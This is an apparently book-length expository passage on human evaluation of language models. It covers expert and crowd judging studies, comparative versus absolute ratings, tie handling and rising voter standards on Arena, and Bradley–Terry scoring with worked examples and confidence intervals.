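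Prolific found more consistency in how each person judges. In about 42% of votes, the preferred model won on nearly every question, and in about 17% it lost on at least one of the four specific questions. People who showed one of these patterns were markedly more likely than chance to show it again, even with different models and topics. This could reflect a stable way of weighing answers, or partly a habit of filling in forms, such as ticking the same column all the way down. A single overall impression accounted for 65% of the variation in people's answers to the five questions, so the questions are far from independent.

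Prolific's best attempt to predict people's choices from their conversations was right about 66% of the time. Prolific had not yet asked the same people to repeat the same comparisons, so it could not tell how much of the error came from personal taste and how much from people choosing inconsistently.

HUMAINE represents the US and UK better than Arena does, but it does not represent the rest of the world. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* says the pool now also includes people from other regions, such as Asia-Pacific and the Middle East, though the core study is still limited to the US and UK.

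### Experts judge professional work

A layperson's preference is poor evidence of the quality of a legal memo or an architect's drawing. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), developed at OpenAI, therefore relies on people who do the work for a living. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with the professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

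Of the seven models OpenAI tested for the paper, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Experts most often rejected the models' work because it did not fully follow the instructions. They also cared about presentation. Claude was strongest on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy, so a win did not necessarily mean the work was more correct. The comparisons were not always blind, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

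Even experts in the same occupation often disagreed. Their agreement was 71%, counting half a point when one called a tie and the other picked a side. Choosing at random among a win, a tie and a loss would give 56%, so the experts' agreement was only about a third of the way from chance to perfect. More expertise evidently doesn't remove differences of judgement when work can be good in several ways.

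Newer models are still tested on GDPval tasks. In September 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. Turn counts describe how the models worked, so they can't be compared with the 47.6%, which reflects what experts thought of the results.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test, because an AI agent must deliver a whole freelance project. The 240 projects, in fields such as architecture, game development and video production, came mostly from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. Half of them had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. Three trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as satisfying the brief equally well. The researchers first tried detailed checklists,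 but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model of that name had reached 41.3% at high effort by November 2026, almost twice the 21.3% of the next-best model in the same table.

In the 2025 tests, evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time about whether work was acceptable. That is higher than GDPval's 71%, but almost all the work failed, and two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of it would agree 95% of the time. At a pass rate of 41.3%, chance agreement would be only about 52%, so 94.4% would now be impressive. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work grew more complex.

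Evaluators also compared the work of two agents directly and could call a tie. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and preferred opposite agents in only 5.9% of cases. These results are better evidence that evaluators noticed the same differences in quality.

Evaluators took about 11 minutes on average to decide whether a project was acceptable. That is long enough to notice a missing file or a crude drawing, but perhaps not a hidden fault that a client would discover later. The researchers reduced this risk by rechecking all the work that evaluators had passed. But the "reasonable client" is imaginary, and the real client might have been easier or harder to please.

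### Should judges who disagree share one ranking?

Critics argue that overall rankings treat one group's preferences, or a mixture that fits nobody well, as if they were everyone's. Petrova and colleagues consider a single leaderboard insufficient because it hides differences between groups, and PRISM's researchers doubt that any one model can satisfy a whole population. Averaging can also unintentionally favour the majority. If 80% of voters slightly prefer model A and 20% strongly prefer model B, A wins 80% of the votes, because votes don't record how strongly each voter prefers a model.

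The strongest reason for a single ranking is that much disagreement comes from error rather than taste, and averaging many judgements cancels random errors. In PRISM, for example, larger groups chose better models than smaller ones did. Splitting the same votes by age or country makes each ranking less certain, just as splitting them by topic does. A fully personal ranking is even less practical because, as Jia and colleagues point out, each user would have to compare dozens of models across hundreds of requests.

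People's preferences also overlap a good deal. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues trained one model on the pooled preferences of PRISM's participants and another that was also adapted to each participant's own preferences. Two years later, some of the same people tried both. On a 100-point scale, they rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the ordinary Llama model, and the personalised model only 1.5 points above the pooled one. When they ranked the models after talking to them, the difference between the pooled and personalised models was too small to distinguish from chance.

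This is some evidence for averaging, but it is not decisive, because PRISM had collected only about five conversations from each person, which gave the personalised model little to learn from. People may differ in ways that would take far more data to discover.

How much disagreement between judges matters depends on who is choosing the model. A company that must give all its customers the same assistant needs one ranking, preferably from judges who resemble those customers, with separate results for any large group that the winner would serve badly. Someone choosing only for themselves doesn't need the judges to agree, because they can use the overall ranking to find a few good models and then try those on their own requests.

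## Should judges compare two answers or rate one?

How much judges agree depends partly on what they are asked to do. Arena's voters compare two answers, while HELM Instruct's judges rate each answer on its own. OpenAI's contractors did both when they evaluated InstructGPT. Comparing tends to be faster and more consistent, but only a rating can show whether an answer is good enough.

### Why comparing is easier

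Two people with the same opinion of an answer may rate it differently on a scale from 1 to 7, because each has to decide what a 5 means. Comparing two answers avoids this problem because it doesn't require a scale. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) cites studies in which teachers assessed pupils' writing more consistently and accurately by comparing pieces in pairs.

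*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks, with 100 participants in each. Some participants gave numbers, such as the distance between two cities, and the others only said which of two numbers was larger. The researchers turned the first group's numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. People who compared directly did better on all seven tasks. On distances, they were wrong 17% of the time, against 46% for people who gave numbers, and they typically finished in 84 seconds instead of 305.

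The task most like judging a language model's answers was judging advertising taglines. It had no right answers, so the researchers measured how often participants disagreed with each other. Participants disagreed slightly less when comparing taglines (29%) than when rating them (31%).

A comparison also carries less information than a rating, because it doesn't show how much better the winner is. Shah and colleagues calculated that the error in the final estimates shrinks at the same rate in both formats as judgements accumulate. Comparing is therefore better only if single comparisons are reliable enough to make up for the lost detail. They recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers, but open-ended requests to a language model rarely have a known answer.

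Experts judging matters of taste also seem to agree more when they compare. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings in both formats, on qualities such as composition and brush technique. Agreement among the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 when they compared paintings and 0.697 when they rated them. They made far more comparisons than ratings, but the gap remained when the researchers used equal numbers of each.

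However, the comparisons alone could not show where a painting belonged on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers also needed fixed points, which were the ratings on which the experts had closely agreed. Two standard methods of turning comparisons into scores gave results that differed by an average of 0.16 points with these fixed points and 0.28 without them.

### What a rating adds

Zhang and colleagues designed HELM Instruct around absolute ratings because a relative score is hard to interpret. At the time, GPT-4 scored 1162 on Arena. That score ranked GPT-4 above another model, Vicuna-33B, but did not show whether 1% or half of its answers contained made-up information.

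They also objected to asking only which answer is better. In one of their examples, someone asks how to get rid of the smell in their gym shoes. One answer suggests, in two sentences, washing the shoes with a mild detergent or using a deodorizer. The other gives seven tips, including baking soda and a night in the freezer, and ends with a summary. A reasonable person could prefer the long answer because it is more complete or the short one because it is more concise.

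Suppose that a judge gives the short answer 3 out of 5 for completeness and 5 for conciseness, and gives the long answer 5 and 2. If *w* is the weight that the judge puts on completeness, the overall scores are

short answer: 3*w* + 5(1 − *w*)

long answer: 5*w* + 2(1 − *w*).

The long answer wins if *w* is above 0.6. A vote shows only whether the judge's *w* is above or below 0.6. The separate ratings show what each answer does well, so a developer whose model loses such votes can tell whether to add detail or remove it.

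A benchmark can also split comparisons by criterion, as Prolific's HUMAINE does with its five questions, but an answer can beat the other on all five and still be too poor to use.

### How HELM Instruct works

HELM Instruct's judges see one answer at a time and grade it from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. Each criterion has a multiple-choice question with a description of every grade. Zhang and colleagues took at most 100 instructions from each of seven collections, which they call scenarios. Six are existing test sets and dialogue datasets, and the seventh is a set of popular ChatGPT prompts on subjects such as health and marketing.

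They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Cohere's Command. The evaluators were workers on Mechanical Turk, workers hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. GPT-4 and Claude therefore graded their own answers as well as the other models'.

The researchers tested 19 Mechanical Turk workers who had done well on an earlier project and kept the 16 who scored above 85%. The test used 17 examples that the researchers had graded themselves, and a grade within one point of theirs counted as correct. That is lenient on a five-point scale, because a worker who always answered 4 would be right whenever the researchers' grade was 3, 4 or 5. Scale's workers took a screening test based on the same examples and had to pass hidden checks as they worked. Two workers from each platform graded every answer, which on Mechanical Turk cost $0.76 per answer before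 fees.

GPT-4 did best overall, with the highest average in 10 of the 20 combinations of criterion and evaluator. Claude was strongest on understandability and harmlessness, though often by a narrow margin. Many models came close to full marks for understandability, and the lowest grades were for helpfulness and conciseness. A ranking of the four models could not have shown that all of them had more room to improve on some criteria than others.

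The evaluators agreed only moderately. Across all criteria, the correlation between two evaluators' grades for individual answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.72. They disagreed most about conciseness and understandability. The low agreement on understandability may matter less than it seems, because the language models usually gave full marks for it, which left little variation to correlate.

The difference on conciseness is more serious because both language models graded more harshly than people did. A 3 from GPT-4 does not mean the same thing as a 3 from a crowdworker. Absolute ratings depend on each judge's standard, so scores from different judges may not be comparable.

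### When the two formats disagree

People can also judge the same answers differently depending on whether they rate or compare them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs of answers. They counted the higher-rated answer as the winner and equal ratings as a tie. The ratings and comparisons gave the same result in only 40.6% of cases. About 33% would have matched by chance if the two formats had been unrelated.

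Most mismatches were cases where one format gave a tie and the other a winner, which happened in 45% of all pairs. The two formats picked opposite winners in 14%. All the answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small early model, so many pairs were probably close in quality. People disagree about close pairs even within one format, which accounts for some of the mismatch. But the format can also change what people notice. In one example, people who compared two answers chose the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated each answer separately marked the denser one down.

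The format also affected which of two reward models looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one on comparisons and the other on ratings, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. Human judges then evaluated the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When the judges compared answers, the model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When the judges rated answers, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points. These two gains are nearly equal, so rating mostly removed the comparison-trained model's lead rather than reversing the order.

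### What "tie" and "both are bad" mean

Arena's "both are bad" button adds a limited absolute rating to a comparison. A judge may struggle to choose between two excellent recipes or two inedible ones, but should press the button only for the inedible pair. Early Arena scoring code treated "both are bad" as a tie and gave each model half a win. In *Human level representation?*, a discussion on the AI platform Hugging Face, one user suggested counting it as a loss to an imaginary perfect AI.

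Researchers now often distinguish a tie from a vote that "both are bad". *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each answer and treats "both are bad" as a separate outcome. Stanford AIMS Lab scores a tie as 0.5 and "both are bad" as 0 in its version of Arena's data.

Counting a draw as half a win for each model moves their scores closer together, which makes sense only if a draw is evidence that the models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using three Arena datasets in which 30% to 40% of votes were draws, a share that probably includes "both are bad" votes. They went through the battles in order, predicted each result from the models' scores so far, and then updated the scores. Ignoring draws in the updates improved their predictions by 0.5% to 3% on average,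 depending on the scoring system, even though they still had to predict draws.

Draws seemed to depend more on the type of request than on the difference between the models' scores, which had little effect. They were 37% more likely on requests that GPT-4.1 labelled as very easy and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, where two models can easily give the same correct answer.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) appears to contradict this. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, it found that more evenly matched pairs tended to tie more often (a correlation of −0.575 between a pair's tie rate and its winning margin). Both results can hold, because the request may have more influence than the models do in a single battle, while the differences between requests largely average out over hundreds of battles. One tie is therefore weak evidence that two models are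 equal, and a high tie rate over many battles is better evidence.

The "both are bad" votes can also measure dissatisfaction. AI Engineer (2026), a conference for software developers, describes a talk by Gostev, who calculated the share of these votes in battles between Arena's top 25 models. Including only those models prevents weak ones from skewing the result.

This share probably understates how often a single assistant disappoints people. Suppose two models each give an unacceptable answer to 20% of requests. If their failures are independent, both fail on only 4% of requests (0.2 × 0.2), and if they fail on the same requests, both fail on 20%. Either way, someone who uses only one of them gets an unacceptable answer 20% of the time.

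### Rising standards on Arena

Even a direct verdict that an answer is unacceptable can change in meaning over time. Users often complain that an AI assistant has got worse. Sometimes the company has changed the model, but users may also have come to expect more.

To separate these explanations, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on 2,231 pairs of unchanged models. Some models were dated versions that their developers had promised not to alter, and others were open models whose published files stayed the same. They left out names such as "gemini-pro", which a company can attach to a new model at any time.

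Chen and colleagues describe a voter as having a threshold *r*, the lowest quality that the voter will accept. If the voter thinks the two answers have qualities *q*_A and *q*_B, the voter rejects both when

max(*q*_A, *q*_B) < *r*

and otherwise picks the better one. Suppose that the answers are worth 6 and 4. A voter with a threshold of 5 picks the first answer, and a voter with a threshold of 7 presses "both are bad", although both voters think that the first answer is better. Rejections can also increase because voters notice more faults, which lowers *q* instead of raising *r*. The researchers call voters pickier in both cases.

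Stronger models kept joining Arena, so a monthly average over all battles would mix changes in the models with changes in the voters. The researchers instead compared each pair only with itself. They gave every pair its own baseline and estimated one trend for all of them:

share of "both are bad" votes = the pair's baseline + β × months since May 2023.

Here β is the average monthly change in the verdict on the same two models. The researchers repeated the calculation for the other kinds of vote, with these results in percentage points per month:

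| Outcome for the same pair of models | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 | 0.00 |

These are large increases, given that "both are bad" made up only 17.1% of the votes. Rejections also increased in each of the 14 pairs that voters had judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

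In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often in August as in January. The 95% confidence interval includes changes of up to 1.9 points in either direction, while rejections rose by about 14 points. Comparisons were less stable in 2023. The stronger model's share of decisive votes fell by as much as 9.4 points during the first months, when there were few votes and models.

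### Other explanations for the rise

Harder questions seem to explain little of the rise in rejections. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for each prompt's language, length, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven labels of difficulty, the trend fell only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. It was still 1.30 points for easy English prompts with a single reply. But the log does not contain the prompts themselves, so they could not compare verdicts on identical requests. Rejections also rose on a set of frequently repeated prompts, but there were too few votes to rule out chance.

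A company can also change how it runs a model without changing the model itself, for example by adding hidden instructions or capping the length of its answers. Many such changes would affect answer length. When the researchers used only pairs of models whose answers had stayed about the same length, rejections still rose by 1.16 points a month.

Changes to Arena's voting page don't seem to explain the rise either. At the eleven major changes during the period, the share of "both are bad" votes shifted up or down by an average of 1.6 points, about the same as on other dates the researchers chose for comparison. The share also kept rising between changes.

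The last possibility is that the voters changed. Arena might have attracted enthusiasts at first and sceptics later. To test this, the researchers compared each voter's earlier and later votes. Among 24,508 voters who appeared in the log over at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same two models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month. Newcomers also became more likely to reject both answers in their first vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived.

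The log identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people in an office, and a regular voter on a new network looks like a newcomer. These errors make comparisons of each voter's earlier and later votes less exact, but they would not obviously make every group look harsher over time.

The evidence that voters became pickier is therefore fairly strong, but the reason is less certain. Chen and colleagues suggest that people judge an answer against all the AI they have used, so better models elsewhere make an old one seem worse. An average model on Arena in August 2024 would beat an average one from May 2023 about 78% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across all battles was almost unchanged, at 20.6% compared with 19.4%.

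This fits the explanation well. But Arena's models improved so steadily that nobody can separate the effect of their improvement from other trends over the same months, and the log does not record what voters used elsewhere. Voters were also no harsher immediately after seeing a strong model, so any effect of better models must build up slowly.

The log ends in August 2024, so it cannot show whether standards kept rising after that. Arena's 2025 release covers only about three months. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* notes that the site officially launched a new interface during that time, so a change in these votes could reflect the new design.

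### Using unchanged models as a reference

A benchmark can correct for judges' changing standards if it keeps some old models in the test. Suppose judges reject 20% of an assistant's answers one year and 30% the next. If the rejection rate for several unchanged models also rises by 10 points, the assistant has probably not got worse. If their rate rises by only 4 points, something else must explain the other 6.

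Chen and colleagues tried this correction on 18 unchanged models with many votes. Before the correction, 17 of them appeared to be getting significantly worse, and rejections rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. For each model, they then subtracted the monthly changes calculated from pairs that did not include it, which reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month.

The correction removes any change that affects all models equally, including a shift towards harder requests, so it is useful even if the researchers are wrong about why rejections rose, but its success does not prove that voters became pickier. It can also hide a rise in customers' expectations, which a company needs to know about because an assistant that meets the standards of 2023 would then disappoint them. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing both the corrected and the uncorrected figures.

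Comparisons are better for ranking models, because judges don't need to share a standard or keep it constant. But a ranking doesn't show whether users find any of the models acceptable, and a model can rise in it while a larger share of people reject its answers. Anyone who wants to know whether a model is good enough needs absolute judgements, with a record of who made them and when.

A benchmark can collect both comparisons and ratings. Chen and colleagues suggest asking voters to choose the better answer and to say whether each one is acceptable.

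*MENLO* (2025), a test of how natural answers sound in 47 languages, combines the formats by pairing answers to the same prompt and grading them with a detailed five-point marking scheme. LLM judges graded considerably better when they saw both answers at once than when they saw one answer alongside three graded examples. People may also grade better when they see two answers, but that experiment tested only LLM judges.

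Extra questions also take time. Paid judges can answer them as part of the job, but LMArena does not pay its voters and tells them not to feel pressured to vote, so a longer form could mean fewer votes.

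## How do votes become a ranking?

Arena turns votes into a ranking by giving each model a score, chosen so that the scores together predict the votes as well as possible. This method is called the Bradley–Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. If Arena ranked models by their share of wins, a model compared mostly with weak ones would look better than it is. Arena also can't rely on direct comparisons between every pair, because its text leaderboard ranks 427 models, which makes 90,951 possible pairs. Its 9.2 million votes would give each pair only about 100 if spread evenly, and many pairs have never been compared because the older model left the site before the newer one arrived.

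### From odds to a likelihood

Suppose that every model has a strength *p*, and that A beats B with odds of *p*_A to *p*_B. A model of strength 4 then beats a model of strength 2 two times in three:

P(A beats B) = *p*_A / (*p*_A + *p*_B).

Writing each strength as *p* = e^*s* and dividing the top and bottom by e^*s*_A gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B)).

This is the formula OpenAI used for its reward model, except that *s* is now the score of a model, called its Bradley–Terry score, rather than the score of a single answer. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change the result.

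Under this formula, odds multiply. If A beats B with odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C with odds of 2 to 1, then A must beat C with odds of 4 to 1. This lets Arena rank models that nobody has compared directly, but it is also a strong assumption about how people choose.

The likelihood of a set of scores is the probability that those scores give to the votes people actually cast. If votes are independent, the likelihood is the product of one probability per vote, and its logarithm is a sum:

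log L = Σ *w*_ij log P(i beats j),

where *w*_ij is the number of votes for model i over model j. The best-fitting scores are those that make this sum as large as possible. A small increase in A's score adds to the sum in proportion to 1 − P for every vote A won, and subtracts in proportion to P for every vote A lost, where P is the predicted chance that A would win. At the maximum these effects cancel, so that for every model

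actual wins = Σ *n*_Aj P(A beats j),

where *n*_Aj is the number of votes between A and j. In other words, each model's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number.

### Fitting three models by hand

Suppose 30 people compare each pair of three models, A, B and C. A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 22 votes to 8. A has 44 votes in total, B has 30 and C has 16.

Rearranging the condition above gives a rule for improving a guess:

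new *p*_A = A's wins / [*n*_AB / (*p*_A + *p*_B) + *n*_AC / (*p*_A + *p*_C)].

If every strength starts at 1, A's new strength is 44 / (15 + 15) = 1.47. B's is 30/30 = 1 and C's is 16/30 = 0.53, so the three are in the ratio 2.75 : 1.88 : 1. A second round gives 3.50 : 2.04 : 1 and a third gives 3.76 : 2.03 : 1. Further rounds converge to 4 : 2 : 1.

These strengths predict that A beats B in 4/6 of 30 votes and C in 4/5 of 30 votes. A's predicted total is therefore 20 + 24 = 44 wins, as required. B's is 10 + 20 = 30, and C's is 6 + 10 = 16.

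| Pair | Actual votes | Actual win rate | Predicted votes | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 22–8 | 73% | 20–10 | 67% |
| B against C | 22–8 | 73% | 20–10 | 67% |
| A against C | 22–8 | 73% | 24–6 | 80% |

The scores match the totals exactly but not the results for individual pairs. They predict that A beats C more often than it beats B, but these voters preferred A equally often to both. With 30 votes per pair, chance alone would produce a mismatch at least this large about 15% of the time. With 3,000 votes per pair, the same percentages would be clear evidence that one score per model is not enough to describe the voters' preferences.

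### What the points mean

Arena reports scores on a scale borrowed from Elo, the rating system used in chess:

points = 400 × log₁₀(*p*) + a constant.

A model ten times as strong as another therefore scores 400 points more. In the example, A is 241 points above C, and B is 120 points above C. The constant is arbitrary. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes scoring code that sets it so that Mixtral 8x7B, an old open model, scores exactly 1,114 points.

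Arena first used the Elo method, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game. Chiang and colleagues replaced it with a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the votes at once, because this gives better statistical estimates.

A model that scores *d* points higher than another has a predicted win rate against it of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), counting a tie as half a win.

| Difference in points | Predicted win rate |
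|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% |
| 7 | 51.0% |
| 15 | 52.2% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's leaderboards by the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the scores for 16 to 22 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1520 and Gemini 4 Neon with 1513. By the formula, voters should prefer Carbon to Argon 51.0% of the time and to Neon 52.0% of the time. They should prefer Carbon to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 29th with 1482, only 56% of the time.

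Small changes in score can therefore cause large changes in rank. A week earlier, IT之家 had listed Kimi K3.1 Pro in 24th place with a score of 1485. It then fell five places while losing only 3 points, which lowers its expected win rate against an evenly matched opponent by about 0.4 percentage points. New models entering above it also pushed it down.

### Which pairs Arena shows

Arena does not choose pairs evenly. A vote on a pair that already has thousands of votes adds little information, so Chiang and colleagues designed a rule that favours pairs where one more vote would narrow the confidence interval most. The chance of showing a pair is proportional to

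√(*v*/*n*) − √(*v*/(*n* + 1)),

where *n* is the pair's number of votes so far and *v* measures how much they vary. If *v* is the same for two pairs, one with 100 votes appears about eight times as often as one with 400.

In a simulation based on past votes, this rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates of all pairs to a set precision, while choosing pairs at random needed 6,800. The difference was much smaller for Bradley–Terry scores, at 16,400 votes versus 17,200. Each score already draws on votes against many opponents, so the choice of the next opponent matters less.

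Showing some pairs more often than others can distort the scores. Suppose that, in the example above, Arena had shown A against B ten times as often, so that A won by 220 votes to 80, while the other two results stayed at 22 to 8. An ordinary fit would then match the A–B result more closely. A's lead over B would rise from 120 points to 168, and B's lead over C would fall from 120 to 101, even though voters' preferences had not changed on any pair.

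To prevent this, Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's weight by the probability that Arena would show that pair. Each A–B vote would then count a tenth as much, and the strengths would return to 4 : 2 : 1. If the Bradley–Terry model described voters perfectly, the scores would be nearly the same with or without the weights. Because it doesn't, the scores depend on which comparisons are included in the fit, and therefore on which models developers enter or withdraw.

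### Confidence intervals and ranks

Chiang and colleagues considered two ways to calculate confidence intervals. The bootstrap draws new samples from the existing votes, refits the scores each time and measures how much they vary. The "sandwich" method estimates the error with a formula based on how far the votes fell from the predictions. They chose the sandwich method because its intervals were narrower in large samples. When they simulated votes from known scores, 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time.

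For a model with *n* votes against roughly equal opponents, the margin of error is about ±680/√*n* points, so halving it takes four times as many votes. The published figures roughly follow this rule. IT之家 reported ±8 for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, on 7,252 votes, and ±5 by early September, on 27,189 votes, where the rule gives ±4. The reported margin probably shrank more slowly because the opponents' scores are also uncertain.

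Chiang and colleagues define a model's Arena rank as 1 plus the number of models whose lower limit is above that model's upper limit. The last column below shows the ranks calculated this way from the rounded September figures.

| Place by score | Model | Score | Votes | Interval | Rank by intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ±5 | 27,189 | 1502–1512 | 1 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 1505 ±4 | 72,099 | 1501–1509 | 1 |
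| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1504 ±11 | 2,906 | 1493–1515 | 1 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.7 (high) | 1502 ±4 | 60,103 | 1498–1506 | 1 |
| 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 1499 ±10 | 3,240 | 1489–1509 | 1 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1498 ±3 | 76,015 | 1495–1501 | 2 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1494 ±4 | 61,238 | 1490–1498 | 3 |
| 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | 1494 ±9 | 5,125 | 1485–1503 | 1 |

Six models share first place, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is eighth by score. Claude Opus 4.6 has a higher score than Gemini but ranks second, because its 76,015 votes make it fairly certain that Claude Fable 5 is better. Gemini ranks higher only because it has fewer votes. If the intervals have a 95% chance of containing every model's true score at once, there is at least a 95% chance that no model ranks lower than it should, but the rule gives no such guarantee against a model ranking too high.

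Overlapping intervals also don't prove that two models are equal. If each model's score has a margin of ±5, the intervals overlap until the scores are 10 points apart. But if the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is only about ±7 (√(5² + 5²)), so a lead of 8 points would be statistically significant even though the models share a rank.

Distinguishing two models whose true ratings differ by 2 points, like the top two in September, would take about 230,000 votes for each. Few users would benefit from knowing which model is better, since voters would prefer that model only 50.3% of the time.

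### Similar models have more lopsided results

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the same scores predict every pair equally well, but *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that they predict less accurately when the two models are closely related. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between it and the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against shared opponents implied a win rate of 60.3%.

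A likely reason is that people judge near-copies on the few details that differ. Someone choosing between two recordings of the same symphony may easily notice which is better played. The choice between a symphony and a jazz album depends more on taste, so even a clearly better recording wins less consistently.

Bakshi and colleagues analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. Before looking at the votes, they labelled each pair of models as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, other models from the same company, or unrelated. They then added a multiplier *k* to the formula:

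log-odds that A beats B = *k*(*s*_A − *s*_B).

Unrelated pairs have a *k* of 1. If *k* is higher for related pairs, their votes are more one-sided than their scores imply.

| Relation | Pairs | Multiplier *k* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 |
| Sizes from one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 |
| Other models from one company | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 |

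A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. These figures leave out ties. When the researchers counted ties as half a win for each model, as Arena does, the multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. Related models tied more often, in 44% of votes between versions compared with 35% between unrelated models. But when voters picked a winner between related models, they agreed more on which one.

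Arena's 2025 release gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. These results point the same way but are less certain, because the release has far fewer votes. The effect remained when every model had a separate score for each week, so drift in the votes over time does not explain it. It also remained when scores could vary across 20 topics. Style control, Arena's adjustment for length and formatting, would not remove the effect either, because it shifts the models' scores without changing how strongly a given difference in scores affects the odds.

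The study is named after Luce's axiom, a broader principle that implies the Bradley–Terry formula. Under this axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. The standard counterexample is a commuter who is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. If the city adds an identical blue bus, each option would get a third of the trips under the axiom, but the commuter would more plausibly keep driving half the time and split the rest between the buses.

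Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can't test this directly. Bakshi and colleagues instead asked four language models to choose among three answers. The odds of choosing an unrelated rival over model A rose by about 10% when the third answer came from a model closely related to A rather than from an unrelated model of similar strength. The related model evidently took more of its votes from A than from the rival.

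Much of this effect may come from combining different requests, because related models tend to do well on the same ones. When the researchers compared choices within each request, the rise was only about 3%, too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment also used LLM judges, and people may choose differently.

Correcting for related models hardly changes Arena's ranking. The correlation between the original and corrected orders was 0.9999. Scores changed by 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most, and no model moved more than three places. About 89% of the votes were on pairs of unrelated models, so those votes largely determine the scores.

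The correction matters more to a company that wants to know whether a new model beats its predecessor. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that about 260 votes directly comparing the two models would give the new model's win rate to within about 3 percentage points. Votes comparing either one with other models would leave an error of about 2.5 points, however many the company collected.

### When voters want different things

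The formula also treats all votes as if they came from one typical voter. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can hide the preferences of a large minority. Suppose 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. In any pair, the model earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the votes, so Bradley–Terry ranks a first and f last, even though f is the first choice of 40% of users.

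Haghtalab and colleagues then construct a second population of ten equal groups, in which every pair has the same 60–40 result but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. If people try the top three models and keep the one they like best, everyone in the second population finds their favourite. In the first population, 40% of people see only the three models they like least. No method that uses only each pair's win rate can distinguish these populations, and more votes would not help.

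The researchers propose a fairness condition called local stability. A list of the top *k* models meets it if no more than 1/*k* of users prefer the same outside model to everything on the list. The top three in the first population fail because 40% of users prefer f to all of them, which is more than the limit of a third.

To see whether this could happen on Arena, Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users from its 2025 votes. Using the top 20 models and the 20 largest prompt categories, they treated each category as a group of people with that category's ranking, plus some random variation. With little variation within groups, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five both failed the condition. With moderate variation only the top five failed, and with a lot of variation none failed. The researchers' own two methods met the condition every time.

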